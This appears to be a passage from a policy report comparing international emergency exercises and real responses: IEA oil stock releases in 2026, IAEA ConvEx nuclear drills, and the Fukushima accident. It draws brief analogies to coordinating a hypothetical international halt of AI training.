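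Almost all of the 100 million barrels had already been promised. On 7 October the IEA described them as the remainder of the releases announced in March. JPMorgan analysts had reached the same view before that statement, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026), and the German economy ministry said it would take part in releasing "the volume already determined". Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten* reported that EU governments also regarded the G7 agreement as completing their March commitments. The Governing Board confirmed this reading on 15 October when it agreed to speed up "the remaining volumes".

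The IEA may have arrived at 100 million barrels, not 75 million, by counting from the national pledges in the March table instead of the rounder figure of 400 million. The pledges total 426 million, and subtracting the 325 million already released leaves 101 million. This is compatible with the IEA's own explanation, reported in Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), that some members had released more than they pledged and others planned to.

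By November, members had released 349 million barrels and planned to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026). That would bring the total to about 420 million, some 22 million more than the March stock pledges. On that schedule, at most about a fifth of October's 100 million barrels was additional oil.

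The pace and the choice of fuel did change in October. The planned releases were about twice as fast as those of September and October, and they included 15 million barrels of diesel, nearly all from French and German public stocks. Some members were far behind. Spain had released only 3.7 million of its 11.5 million barrels by mid-October, according to Reuters' *IEA to speed up release of oil stocks* (2026).

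This was the position at the last monthly count before December. If members keep to the schedule, they will have taken almost a year to carry out a decision they made within a day of meeting. Some of that time was intended, since the agreement let each country release oil at a pace suited to its circumstances. *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (Lawler, 2026) reports that the IEA's November forecast had world supply exceeding demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026. Much of the remaining crude will therefore arrive after the general shortage has eased, though diesel was still scarce and a Shafaq News report of 19 November, *IEA* (2026), described the wider crisis as unresolved.

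### Pumps, pipes and the right fuel

An ERE covers consultation, data and the decision, but it does not show whether a member can get its oil out of storage. GAO has examined this in detail for the United States, whose share of a collective action is just over 40%.

The American reserve lies in 60 salt caverns, thousands of feet below the coasts of Texas and Louisiana. To release oil, operators pump river or lake water into the bottom of a cavern, which pushes the oil up through a well and into commercial pipelines or ships. They must be ready to start within 13 days of an order, and appear to have met that standard in 2026, since the first American oil was flowing by late March. In theory, they can sustain 4.4 million barrels a day for 90 days.

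Nobody has tried to reach that rate. In 2022 the President ordered the release of about 1 million barrels a day for six months, just over a fifth of the design maximum. The Department of Energy delivered all 180 million barrels, but had to make repeated emergency repairs to leaking pumps and pipes, postpone construction work, keep staff on extra hours and negotiate with commercial terminals for space. It also learned of a problem that no discussion in Paris was likely to reveal. Oil from some caverns gives off dangerous gases when warm, so the department had treated it with a chemical to reduce them, but refiners were reluctant to accept the treated oil because it might damage their equipment.

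GAO called the 2022 release an "unplanned stress test" and found that the department had never formally evaluated it, although it had evaluated much smaller test sales. Officials agreed that an evaluation would be useful but said other work had taken priority. The department therefore had no after-action report from the reserve's most demanding trial up to that point when the same caverns had to supply another 172 million barrels four years later.

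They were in poor condition to do so. The backlog of major maintenance stood at about $230 million in December 2025. At the Big Hill site, more than 70% of the wells had moderate to severe deformation. At West Hackberry, most caverns have a single well, so a well failure would cut off the oil inside. In 2023 a technical committee found that seven of the reserve's eight delivery streams could not reach their required maximum rates, because of gas pressure or too little remaining oil. Department officials told GAO that they were holding the system together with "Band-Aids".

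Governments can rehearse this part of a release, and the United States held its first test sale in 1985. In 2014 it sold 5 million barrels to see whether the reserve still worked in a changed oil market, and found problems with the capacity of commercial pipelines and storage. Such tests are expensive, though, and they wear out the storage caverns. Engineers designed the purpose-built caverns for about five complete drawdowns. Congress has also ordered regular sales to raise money, which gave the operators practice between 2017 and 2023 but added to the wear.

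The rehearsed procedure also did not ensure that countries got the type of fuel they needed. It sets each member's share of a release as a total quantity of oil, and each government largely decides how much of its stock to hold as crude and how much as refined products. About 71% of the March 2026 pledges were crude, including everything from the United States. Crude is of limited use to a country short of diesel unless a refinery has room to process it, and *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reported that the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. In September the Middle East shipped 1.9 million barrels a day of refined products, down from 4.7 million before the war in Iran, according to *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* (Schuler, 2026).

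IEA members still held more than 200 million barrels of diesel in public emergency stocks in October, after seven months of releases, according to The National's *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (2026). The difficulty with diesel was also foreseeable, because ministers had noted particular problems in diesel markets when they agreed on the second release of 2022, as Hellenic Shipping News' *IEA Member Countries agree to new emergency oil stock release* (2022) reported. An exercise could easily include the choice of fuel by asking each delegation which fuel it would release, from which depot and by what date.

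Judging from the oil record, an AI halt would probably have a similar gap between agreement and execution. Ministers might agree in a day to stop training, but leave the work of stopping it and proving it had stopped to data-centre operators and inspectors who had not attended the exercise.

### How much of the speed exercises can explain

In its compendium entry, the IEA says its exercises have kept officials familiar with the response system and kept the system workable despite staff turnover. This is a self-assessment, and the OECD attached a notice that it had neither endorsed nor assessed the practices in the collection. Outsiders cannot check the claim against the exercise evaluations, which are confidential, or compare members that trained with members that did not, because nearly all of them take part.

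The dates give the claim little support. In March 2022 members decided within five days of the invasion, even though their last ERE had been three years and eight months earlier. In 2026 they took eleven days, despite having held one less than sixteen months before. They had also held exercises in the year before both the quick decision of 2005 and the slow one of 2011. Six cases from very different crises are too few to prove anything, but if recent practice had a large effect on how soon governments act, it would probably show in these dates.

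Political will explains more. The second decision of 2022 came right after the White House decided to release about a million barrels a day from its own reserve, as Rigzone's *IEA Members Agree To New Emergency Oil Stock Release* (2022) reported. In October 2026 the G7 acted first, under pressure from a US president facing midterm elections, and the IEA's members took up the matter five days later. Both times, a powerful government had already made up its mind, so the members only partly followed the rehearsed order, in which the secretariat assesses and then recommends.

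American politics probably does not fully explain the releases. The data company Kpler had expected enthusiasm for them to fade after the US elections on 3 November, but the schedule published ten days after the vote sped them up, according to Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* (2026). By then, eleven European governments had separately pledged 20.5 million barrels of diesel.

Earlier releases are also a strong rival explanation. Members had been through the whole process twice in 2022, under the same executive director, and any that drew up a national plan then could reuse it in 2026. Published information is not enough to separate the effect of the 2022 releases from that of the exercise held sixteen months before the 2026 release.

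The exercises most plausibly helped in the four days between the decision and the first regional totals. Dozens of ministries had to find the right figures and send them in the correct form to the correct address, which is close to what they practise by email. The IEA presumably knows how long each country took to respond in the last exercise and in March 2026. If it published both sets of times, and noted which officials had attended the exercise, others could begin to judge whether the training helped.

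## The IAEA's ConvEx nuclear emergency exercises

Unlike the IEA, the IAEA has released detailed reports on at least two of its exercises, held in 2005 and 2013. The reports give the minute each message reached Vienna and the minute other governments could read it. Readers can therefore check the organisers' conclusions against the record, which does not always support them.

### The three levels in practice

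In ConvEx-1, the IAEA tests whether contact points answer within a time limit it sets, and confirms the contact details it has registered for them. Neither the time limit nor the share of contact points that meet it seems to be public.

ConvEx-2 exercises can cover forecasts of how an accident will develop, as well as requests for assistance. On 3 October 2023, 62 countries and international organisations took part in one called ConvEx-2c, according to Counter-IED Report's *International Exercise Builds Resilience for Emergency Preparedness*. Romania wrote the scenario and played the accident state, the country where the simulated accident happens. This let it practise the role less than two years before it hosted a full-scale exercise.

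The IAEA's short descriptions of these two levels give no fixed schedule and do not mention whether participants are warned. Knowing the date would spoil a ConvEx-1 test in particular, since any office can keep someone by the telephone for a day.

ConvEx-3, the full-scale exercise, takes place every three to five years and builds on a national exercise the host country had already planned. The IAEA has kept to this schedule better than the IEA has kept to its own. The longest gap, from July 2008 to November 2013, was a few months over five years because the agency postponed an exercise after the Fukushima accident.

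### Hosts and participants since 2001

The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) lists a French exercise at the Gravelines plant in May 2001 as the first of the series. The agency's more recent announcements start the series with Romania in 2005. The United Arab Emirates hosted the 2021 exercise, and the table lists the other five exercises.

| Host | Simulated event | Length | Participation |
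|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, May 2005 | Loss of coolant at the Cernavodă plant | 38 hours | 62 states, 8 organisations |
| Mexico, July 2008 | Accident at the Laguna Verde plant | 43 hours | 75 states, 10 organisations |
| Morocco, November 2013 | Radioactive bombs in the port of Tangier Med and in Marrakech | 25 hours | 58 states besides the host, 9 organisations besides the IAEA |
| Hungary, June 2017 | Accident at a nuclear power plant | 36 hours | 82 states, 11 organisations |
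| Romania, June 2025 | Severe accident at Cernavodă | 36 hours | More than 75 states, 10 organisations |

The 2017 figures are forecasts the IAEA made in the week of the exercise. Such forecasts are roughly reliable. Just before the Mexican exercise, the IAEA (2008) expected 74 states to take part and the exercise to last 48 hours. *43-hour Global Drill* (Martincic and Obrentz, 2008) reported 75 states and 43 hours.

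Governments choose their own level of participation, so the number of states taking part shows little about how much each one did. In 2013, 34 of the 58 states registered for the lower level, at which a contact point receives and acknowledges messages. The other 24 also agreed to test parts of their emergency systems.

Finding a host can be hard. The host must simulate a release that affects other countries, keep the exercise going for at least 24 hours, and assign someone to prepare it with the IAEA for a year. The agency wrote to South Korea and China to encourage them to host the exercise then planned for 2012. Morocco offered in July 2011. The IAEA then asked countries with nuclear power programmes to reconsider, but none came forward, so Morocco hosted. As a result, the first full-scale exercise after Fukushima simulated a terrorist attack rather than a reactor accident. The IAEA quotes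 Raoul Awad of the Emirati nuclear regulator as saying that hosting in 2021 had "demanded significant efforts at all levels", though he encouraged other countries to do it.

### Cernavodă, 2005

The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2005) Exercise Report* (2005) describes the first Romanian scenario in detail. At 03:00 UTC on 11 May, a fitting on a fuel channel fails. The reactor shuts down, but the valves that should seal the building stay open, and radioactive material escapes for an hour until repair crews close them. The planners put the chance of such a sequence below 2 in 10 billion a year. They needed an event this unlikely because a milder one would not have required emergency services outside the plant to respond.

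Romania's first notification reached the IAEA at 04:49. The agency published it on its protected website for national authorities at 06:31, three and a half hours after the accident began and two and a half hours after the release had stopped. Some governments heard sooner by other routes. Hungary logged the IAEA's early notification at 7:30 (05:30 UTC, if that was local time). Romania alerted Moldova directly, 27 minutes before the IAEA's message arrived there, and Bulgaria told Ukraine 70 minutes before the IAEA did. Austrian officials said the first international notification came about two hours after the accident, which they considered too slow for protective measures that must start immediately.

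The IAEA reported that its website typically published messages in 5 to 15 minutes, down from over an hour in the previous exercise. But according to its own log, the agency published only 11 of Romania's 27 messages within 15 minutes of receiving them, and the median delay was 28 minutes. Publication was slowest in the first hours, when neighbouring governments had the least information. Seven of the first eight messages took more than an hour. Publication was quick by the evening, slowed again early the next morning, and then recovered.

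The joint environmental emergency unit run by the United Nations' environment programme and humanitarian office did not activate during the exercise. It had failed to receive a test fax beforehand. During the exercise, ten faxes reached the humanitarian office's registry, which forwarded them only to the head of the emergency system, who was apparently away. Evaluators classed both faults as critical. A telephone list would have looked sound, because the number worked and a person had been assigned to it.

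Other offices received too many messages. The European Union runs its own nuclear alert system, and both it and the IAEA forwarded what Romania had already sent. Hungary received three copies of each message, and its duty officer could do little except pass them on from a mobile device. The EU copies sometimes came two hours after the IAEA's, without a reference number to match them, so Austrian staff had to read each one closely to check whether it contained anything new.

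Public statements were the weakest part of the exercise. Romania's local and national authorities issued press releases without coordinating them, and the European Commission could not reach the IAEA's press service. Both graded themselves unsatisfactory on this objective. The working group noted in a footnote to its conclusions that earlier exercises had produced a similar lesson, which was "obviously not learned".

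### Tangier Med and Marrakech, 2013

In the Moroccan scenario, terrorists exploded a bomb containing radioactive caesium in the port of Tangier Med at 07:00 UTC on 20 November, and a second one containing selenium in Marrakech that evening. After the first blast, six possibly contaminated ships left the port without permission for destinations as far apart as Iceland and Chile. This gave distant countries a reason to follow the messages.

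Morocco sent its first report 80 minutes after the explosion. The IAEA published information faster when Morocco submitted it on the agency's standard electronic form than when it sent it by email. The four reports submitted on the form were published within 15 to 39 minutes. Morocco also sent a great deal by email, and the IAEA published 13 of these items as separate documents, with a median delay of 2 hours and 13 minutes. An email warning that the terrorists had threatened more attacks took the same time to publish.

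Moroccan officials said part of the difficulty was that the team dealing with the IAEA had to translate each document and get it reviewed and approved, and at times could not keep up. They recommended adding staff and assigning some of them to the electronic system. An exercise can reveal such a problem with little effort, since it requires only a busy day and two columns of recorded times.

Assistance seemed to arrive faster. Morocco asked for medical help at 11:04, and the first offers, from Belarus and India, came 62 minutes later. NATO's disaster coordination centre warned that governments take much longer to decide what they can spare in a real emergency. In an exercise, they don't have to supply what they offer, as with the hypothetical cargoes in the IEA's early tests. Even so, less routine requests went slowly. The IAEA took almost five hours to forward a request for help with forensic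 evidence, and its log records no offers in reply.

The exercise also revealed that Europol, the EU's police agency, could not give the IAEA or Morocco non-public information about the attackers because it had no cooperation agreement with either. More practice would not have removed this legal obstacle, but the organisations learned of it without a real attack.

### What governments would have told their citizens

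Governments that receive the same information may give their people different advice. In 2013, the IAEA asked participants which protective steps they would have taken. Seventeen countries besides Morocco sent evaluation reports, but only eight listed any.

The lists differed widely. Only Hungary included restrictions on food imports from Morocco, and only Bulgaria would have barred or quarantined some travellers. Pakistan, thousands of kilometres away, listed monitoring its soil for contamination, while Spain, just across the Strait of Gibraltar, did not, although it would have tested food and people. Some of these differences may come from how officials read a long checklist.

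Nine countries answered further questions about how they had made their decisions. About half had relied on criteria drawn up in advance, and the rest had partly improvised. Only one had contacted its neighbours, and three knew something about what other countries were doing. Most relied on the IAEA's assessment of the radiation, which probably kept their decisions from differing more. But most said they would wait no more than six hours for official information before acting on the information they had.

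Governments in an AI halt would probably be no more patient than the officials who answered the questionnaire about radiation. If the official channel were slow, governments might have to act on rumours about a rival's data centres. This is an inference from the officials' answers, and governments in a real rivalry might wait even less time.

Exercises can also show the more modest task facing countries far from the accident. In the 2008 exercise's scenario, the control rods at Mexico's Laguna Verde plant jammed and the reactor would not shut down. According to *Übung ConvEx III*, an account by the Swiss national emergency centre (NAZ), Switzerland was in no danger, so its main job became informing Swiss citizens in Mexico and their relatives. NAZ arranged this with the foreign ministry, which would have prepared a hotline.

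### Faults that appear in both reports

Three weaknesses appear in both the 2005 and the 2013 report. The IAEA was slow to publish some urgent messages, although they reached it by a different route in 2013. The EU and IAEA alert systems did not exchange data automatically, although the European Commission found them much easier to use together in 2013 than before. Some countries also lacked rules for responding to an emergency abroad. Slovenia rated this gap critical in 2005, and in 2013 about half of the countries that answered were still partly improvising.

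The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body within the OECD, runs a separate series of exercises called INEX, which has produced similar findings. The needs identified by participants in the fifth round included real-time communication with other countries and cross-border coordination of protective measures (NEA, 2019).

Public statements did improve. In 2013 the IAEA issued six and shared them with the other organisations, which the report assessed positively. It attributed much of the improvement to experience from Fukushima and the revised joint plan that followed. The 2005 footnote suggests that exercises alone had not been enough.

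Two reports are a small sample, and they describe very different emergencies. Countries' own accounts of the exercises may contain more. For example, NERIS (2018), a European network on nuclear emergency preparedness, lists an Irish conference paper on operational challenges that the 2017 exercise identified in Ireland.

### Who does the grading

Participants mostly grade themselves. In 2005, eight of the 62 states supplied grades, and one of their 39 grades was unsatisfactory. Hungary gave itself "excellent" on every objective, but also reported that its duty officer had been "totally buried" in messages. Slovenia graded itself satisfactory or better throughout, although it reported a critical fault, which under the shared definitions means one that significantly impairs an organisation's ability to do its job. The written comments are therefore much more informative than the grades.

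Many participants give no grades. In 2013, organisers expected an evaluation from all 24 states at the higher level of participation, but ten of them, including the United States, are not on the list of reports received. Only 11 states, counting Morocco, graded their objectives. States that don't reply may well have done worse than those that do, but outsiders have no way to check.

The organisers also evaluate the international part themselves. Rafael Martincic of the IAEA was both lead controller and lead evaluator in 2005. He led the preparation and evaluation of the 2008 exercise and wrote the report on the 2013 exercise. This gave the series continuity, and his reports are frank about the agency's faults, but an outside evaluator might have checked the claim about publishing times against the log.

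Advance notice makes the results look better too. The dates are public, and although the organisers kept the starting time secret in 2013 to test how quickly participants assembled their staff, they held a communication test the day before. This gave participants a day to repair faults such as a broken fax machine. Testing beforehand is a sensible way to avoid wasting a large exercise, but it means that the exercise measures a system in better order than usual.

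Press statements come out before any of this has been analysed. The Mexican exercise ended on 10 July 2008, and Scoop published *Nuclear accident drill in Mexico hailed a 'success' by UN agency* (2008) the next day. Martincic called the exercise a success because it had shown weak points as well as strengths. That is a fair standard for an exercise, but someone who read only the headline would probably think the emergency system had worked.

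### Cernavodă, 2025

Romania held another exercise at the same plant on 24 and 25 June 2025. According to the NEA, 85 national and international organisations took part. Participants simulated protective measures, medical care and trade restrictions, partly on site and partly from their own emergency centres.

Several parts of the design addressed known weaknesses. IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* had promised more attention to harmonising evacuation zones and iodine distribution across borders. The IAEA (2025) reported in its closing statement that Bulgaria and Moldova had coordinated their protective measures. The NEA was to survey what governments outside Romania decided, which should produce a fuller comparison than the voluntary checklist of 2013. The organisers also added threats to physical and computer security, and expanded a social media simulator that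 put press officers under pressure in real time.

It is still unclear how well any of this worked. Carlos Torres Vidal, head of the IAEA's emergency centre, said the exercise had "demonstrated the strength of international cooperation". The NEA wrote that it was still analysing the results with the other organisations to identify gaps, and the IAEA had planned a technical meeting on the lessons.

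More than a year after the 2025 exercise, there appears to be no public evaluation of it. Reports on earlier exercises were ready sooner. In July 2005, two months after the first Romanian exercise, representatives of 60 states considered a report on it at an IAEA meeting, and the final version followed in August. The Moroccan report took about seven months. Both reports are marked "limited distribution", so an evaluation of the 2025 exercise may be circulating among officials.

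If the IAEA publishes a report, the most useful page would be the log of message times. Both Romanian exercises simulated an accident at the same plant, so readers could compare the logs and see whether the first warning still takes three and a half hours to appear on the agency's website.

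## Fukushima in 2011 as a real test of emergency communication

The IAEA has also published message times for a real reactor accident. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors was severely damaged. About 180 experts from 42 countries contributed to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), which records who informed whom, and when. The IAEA was partly reviewing its own conduct, but the times are specific enough for readers to judge that conduct themselves.

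### What officials had rehearsed

The last two full-scale ConvEx exercises before the accident, in 2005 and 2008, each simulated trouble at a single reactor, and the longer one lasted 43 hours. After Fukushima, the IAEA's emergency centre stayed in full response mode for 53 days, about thirty times as long.

The Japanese government's emergency manual called for a national drill every year, followed by a review of the manual. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), coordinated the drills. They were supposed to use the off-site centre, a building near each plant where national and local officials would manage the response together. In October 2008 the government held a drill at Fukushima Daiichi with local authorities, about 600 residents and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

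Japanese planners kept separate arrangements for natural disasters and nuclear accidents. Fukushima Prefecture wrote its plan assuming that the two would not happen at the same time. Training followed the plans, so officials had not practised for a nuclear accident in a region that had also lost its roads, electricity and telephones. After the accident the IAEA told planners to prepare for several reactors failing at once, which suggests that Japan's planners had not done so.

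### From the earthquake to the highest severity rating

All times below are Japanese. The severity ratings use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 14:46 | The earthquake strikes |
| 15:36 | The second tsunami wave floods the plant |
| 15:42 | The plant notifies NISA that it has lost its main power supply; in Vienna, the IAEA's seismic specialists alert its duty manager to the earthquake |
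| 16:21 | The IAEA makes its first contact with NISA |
| 16:45 | The plant reports that emergency cooling systems cannot inject water into Units 1 and 2 |
| 17:06 | The IAEA posts its first alert for other governments |
| 17:45 | NISA's first formal message reaches the IAEA and mentions only another plant, Onagawa |
| 18:45 | NISA's second message mentions Fukushima Daiichi |
| 19:03 | The prime minister declares a nuclear emergency |
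| 21:23 | He orders people within 3 km to evacuate |
| 12 March, 05:44 | He extends the evacuation to 10 km |
| 18:25 | He extends it to 20 km |
| 12 March | Japan provisionally rates the accident at Unit 1 at level 4 |
| 15 March | Japan tells people 20 to 30 km away to stay indoors, and asks the IAEA for experts |
| 17 March | The United States advises its citizens to move at least 80 km away; the IAEA's Director General arrives in Tokyo |
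| 18 March | Japan raises the rating to level 5 |
| 12 April | Japan raises it to level 7 |
| 3 May | The IAEA's emergency centre leaves full response mode |

The severity ratings probably did more harm than good. Japan at first rated each reactor separately and used the scale to inform the public, so every increase looked like more bad news. Some foreign authorities disputed the ratings. The jump to level 7 in April reflected a new estimate of how much radioactive material had already escaped, but newspaper readers could easily have thought the reactors had just got much worse.

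### Late messages and conflicting advice

NISA's first formal message naming Fukushima Daiichi reached the IAEA three hours after the plant had notified NISA, and two hours after the plant had reported the loss of emergency cooling. In the 2005 exercise, Romania's first notification had taken less than two hours. The IAEA had evidently learned about Fukushima informally before NISA's message arrived, because six minutes earlier, at 18:39, it had asked weather centres to forecast where a release from the plant would travel.

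The IAEA passed on later news faster. Unit 1 exploded at 15:36 on 12 March, and the IAEA sent its update to other governments just over three hours later. After Unit 3 exploded on 14 March, the IAEA sent confirmation within 44 minutes.

The early messages also contained little information. At first, the IAEA received mostly the prime minister's press releases in Japanese, which its staff translated unofficially to save time. Its regular status reports did not cover radiation levels on and around the site until 16 March, or contamination of food and water until 20 March.

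Part of the problem was that Japan had not registered enough of the right offices with the IAEA. Its official contacts were the foreign ministry, NISA and two other ministries, but not the prime minister's emergency headquarters or the health ministry, which handled much of the response. The IAEA found out only later that the headquarters was giving the public information that other countries could have used. The health ministry alerted WHO within a few hours through the channel set up under the health regulations.

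NISA officials seemed unfamiliar with the IAEA's manual for emergency messages. Communication improved after the IAEA's Director General visited Tokyo and the IAEA stationed liaison officers there.

An exercise could have revealed most of these faults if the people who would run the response had taken part. It could also have revealed some faults outside Japan. Many governments did not acknowledge the IAEA's first alert, so the agency's staff had to telephone them. The ConvEx-1 exercise is designed to test whether contact points respond. The IAEA's public websites crashed during the first weekend and intermittently for two weeks. The agency held its first press conference on 14 March, three days after the tsunami.

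Japan made little use of the formal channel for requesting help. The IAEA offered assistance about an hour after the tsunami and again the next day, and it asked countries in its assistance network what they could supply. Japan requested IAEA experts on 15 March but never invoked the Assistance Convention, and it took most of its help directly from other governments. It had no procedure for receiving that help, and officials struggled to work out what equipment they needed, when it would arrive and where to store it. Governments practise requesting and offering help in ConvEx exercises, but practising how to receive it is just as useful.

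Foreign governments gave their citizens in Japan very different advice. In an NEA survey, 32 countries described what they had recommended. Some told their nationals to follow Japanese instructions. Others told them to leave the area within 80 to 100 km of the plant, or the whole Tokyo region. One government advised people up to 250 km away to take iodine tablets as a precaution, and at least seven made sure aircraft were available for those who wanted to leave. Border screening levels also varied. The European Commission used 0.2 microsieverts an hour for goods, and Singapore used 1.

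### What the IAEA could not publish

The IAEA's role was to verify official information and pass it on, not to forecast the course of the accident or assess its possible consequences. More practice would therefore not have allowed it to tell governments and journalists how bad the accident might become, which was what they most wanted to know.

The agency had some capacity for such work. On 15 March it set up teams to analyse conditions at the reactors and the radiation measurements. Two days later its emergency centre made its own estimate of the release so that a weather centre in Montreal could model the spread in more detail. On 24 March it posted the results on its website for governments. The rule was therefore probably the main obstacle to a public forecast, though the agency also had too little data in the first few days to produce a good forecast.

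An independent assessment might not have brought governments' advice into line, though a trusted one might have narrowed the range. The IAEA names lack of information as one reason for the differences. But when the survey asked for the technical basis of each recommendation, governments instead cited national policy and what was practical. A government worried about its citizens abroad may also prefer to be too cautious, whatever the agency says.

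Judging from the nuclear case, an AI halt would probably raise the same question about its inspectors. States would need to settle beforehand whether the inspectors could publish their own findings or only pass on what each government had declared. Rival states would probably find this harder to settle than IAEA members did.

### The prime minister's office and the off-site centre

Japan had a detailed plan for who would decide what. The plant would report to NISA, which would judge whether the event was a nuclear emergency and draft the declaration and orders. The prime minister would approve the declaration and lead a national headquarters. Once the off-site centre was working, he would hand over some of his powers, including the power to order evacuations, to a local headquarters there.

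The local part of this plan failed almost immediately. The off-site centre, 5 km from the plant, had lost power, telephones and fax by about 16:00 on 11 March. The senior vice-minister who was to take charge left Tokyo around that time, but the roads were so badly damaged that the 250 km journey took him about eight hours. Only one of six nearby towns sent anyone. The centre began partial operation at 03:20 the next morning, and less than two and a half hours later the prime minister ordered the area it was in to be evacuated. On 15 March rising radiation forced the staff to move to a public hall 60 km from the plant.

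In Tokyo, the prime minister worked from the fifth floor of his office with a group of ministers, officials and TEPCO staff. This group was separate from the national headquarters and did not always share information with it. He issued evacuation orders without involving the secretariat that was supposed to draft them. The government had rehearsed the official procedure before the accident, so a lack of practice does not explain the departure from it. One reason was that the group could not get clear answers. The head of NISA, for example, could not give any details when the prime minister asked him to explain the plant's first report. The government declared an emergency more than two hours after the plant had reported the loss of emergency cooling.

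The next day's decision about seawater shows how dangerous the confusion was. At 17:55 on 12 March the industry ministry, to which NISA belonged, ordered TEPCO to pump seawater into Unit 1. A few minutes later the prime minister withheld his approval, because he feared that the water might restart a nuclear chain reaction and did not think his advisers had addressed that risk. Apparently nobody told him about the ministry's order. Pumping began at 19:04 without his office knowing, and at about 19:25 his office told the plant to wait. TEPCO's headquarters and the plant's emergency centre agreed to suspend the pumping, but the site superintendent continued because he believed it was vital. The prime minister approved it half an hour later.

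Inside the plant, the 27 people around the emergency centre's table also did not share information well, according to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026). Some control-room staff thought one of Unit 1's cooling systems had stopped working, but this never reached the centre as the control room's agreed view. Decision-makers in Tokyo would therefore have had poor information even with a perfect chain of command.

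### The unused radiation forecasts

Japan planned to base its evacuation orders on a computer model called SPEEDI. The industry ministry would use data from the plant to estimate how much radioactive material might escape. The science ministry would enter that estimate into SPEEDI to predict radiation doses around the plant. Officials would then compare those doses with set limits to decide who should leave.

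The loss of power cut off the plant data that the first step required. Officials still ran SPEEDI with an assumed release, which shows where the wind would carry the material but not how much would arrive. The results did not guide the prime minister's orders, which applied to circular zones around the plant. The government first published a SPEEDI map on 23 March. By then thousands of people from the town of Namie had sheltered in a district to the north-west, which the radioactive plume reached on 15 March.

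Weather centres in Tokyo, Beijing and Obninsk in Russia were producing similar charts for the IAEA, also from an assumed release. The agency posted the first of them on its protected website at 02:05 on 13 March. Foreign officials could therefore see a rough forecast of the plume ten days before the Japanese public saw one from SPEEDI.

For Namie, the problem may simply have been a failure to pass on a useful map, but the first evacuation orders should not have depended on the model. IAEA standards already treated a loss of core cooling as sufficient reason to start protecting the public. The plant reported such a loss at 16:45 on 11 March, and the prime minister's first evacuation order came more than four and a half hours later. Under the IAEA's approach, local officials could have begun moving people without a forecast, and used the forecast afterwards to decide where to send them.

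A drill could have shown that SPEEDI, Japan's radiation forecasting system, could not usefully predict doses without data from the plant. Even after such a drill, the government would have had to change its rules before officials could order an evacuation based on the reactor's condition alone, because Japan had no rule for that.

### Why Japan did not hold harder drills

A more severe drill would not have been hard to design. If the organisers had switched off the power at the off-site centre and declared the main roads closed, participants would soon have found that they needed another building. A drill is less likely to have stopped the prime minister from working from the fifth floor, because a leader who mistrusts what he is hearing tends to gather his own advisers, whatever he has practised.

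The larger obstacle was political. In 2006 officials tried to bring Japan's emergency guidance into line with IAEA standards, but the authorities could not agree. One concern was that people living near nuclear plants had heard for years that a major accident would not happen, so it would be very hard to explain why the government was now preparing for one. The IAEA's Director General later wrote that people in Japan had widely assumed an accident on this scale to be "simply unthinkable", and that neither the regulators nor the government had challenged the assumption. A realistic drill would have been as hard to explain as the new guidance. American officials had similar motives when they narrowed the IEA's fifth oil-sharing test, because they feared what people would conclude about their policy from a harder exercise.

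TEPCO learned from the 2007 earthquake that hit its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and built an earthquake-resistant emergency building at Fukushima Daiichi, with its own power supply and filtered air. The building opened in July 2010, eight months before the tsunami, and staff directed the response from it. TEPCO had also improved its procedures for evacuating workers, which probably saved lives when the tsunami hit.

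### The reforms and how they have performed

After the accident, IAEA members unanimously adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, and many of its main actions concern emergency preparedness (IAEA (2013)). The plan gave the agency the role it had lacked, so in a nuclear emergency it must now analyse the available information, explain the possible consequences and forecast how the accident might develop. In 2013 IAEA members clarified that this role covers all nuclear and radiological emergencies, not just those at power plants.

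The agency also moved official messages to a single web platform, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). USIE replaced the old site for governments in June 2011, so soon after the accident that work on it had probably begun beforehand. A new manual for emergency messages followed in 2012, and international organisations revised their joint plan in 2013. Japan proposed that the assistance network also cover equipment for stabilising a damaged plant, and the IAEA adopted part of the proposal.

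Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator. According to the IAEA, Japan's reforms gave regulators clearer responsibilities and more authority. Homma explains in *Toward Enhancing Preparedness and Response Arrangements and Capabilities for a Nuclear Emergency(1)* that the new body wrote an emergency guide in line with international standards, which officials had failed to do in 2006.

The Moroccan exercise of November 2013 was an early trial of the IAEA's reforms. The electronic form was much faster than email, but a government under pressure still sent much of its information by email. Other countries relied on the IAEA's radiation assessment, which suggests that the agency's new role meets a need.

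That exercise involved radioactive bombs, so it did not test whether the agency could forecast how a failing reactor would behave. The 2025 exercise at Cernavodă simulated a severe reactor accident, which was closer to Fukushima, but without a public evaluation outsiders cannot tell how good the forecasts were.

The reforms also depend on a state admitting that something has happened. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. Governments shared their measurements with the IAEA, but none reported an accident. The measurements suggested a source in the southern Urals in Russia, but the Russian government denied that an accident had happened.

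## WHO simulation exercises and the test of COVID-19

The health regime has a partial remedy for a government that stays silent. Under the IHR, WHO can consider press reports and other unofficial information and ask the state concerned to verify them. It did so on 1 January 2020, after reports of unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan. About six weeks earlier, 46 governments in WHO's European region had practised reporting a new virus.

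### How WHO checks whether states are ready

WHO has four ways of checking states' capacities. The only compulsory one is a self-assessment that every state must complete each year. A state can also invite a Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts and national officials score its capacities together, hold simulation exercises, and review its response to real events. A government can therefore meet its reporting duty without letting anyone else test the arrangements it describes.

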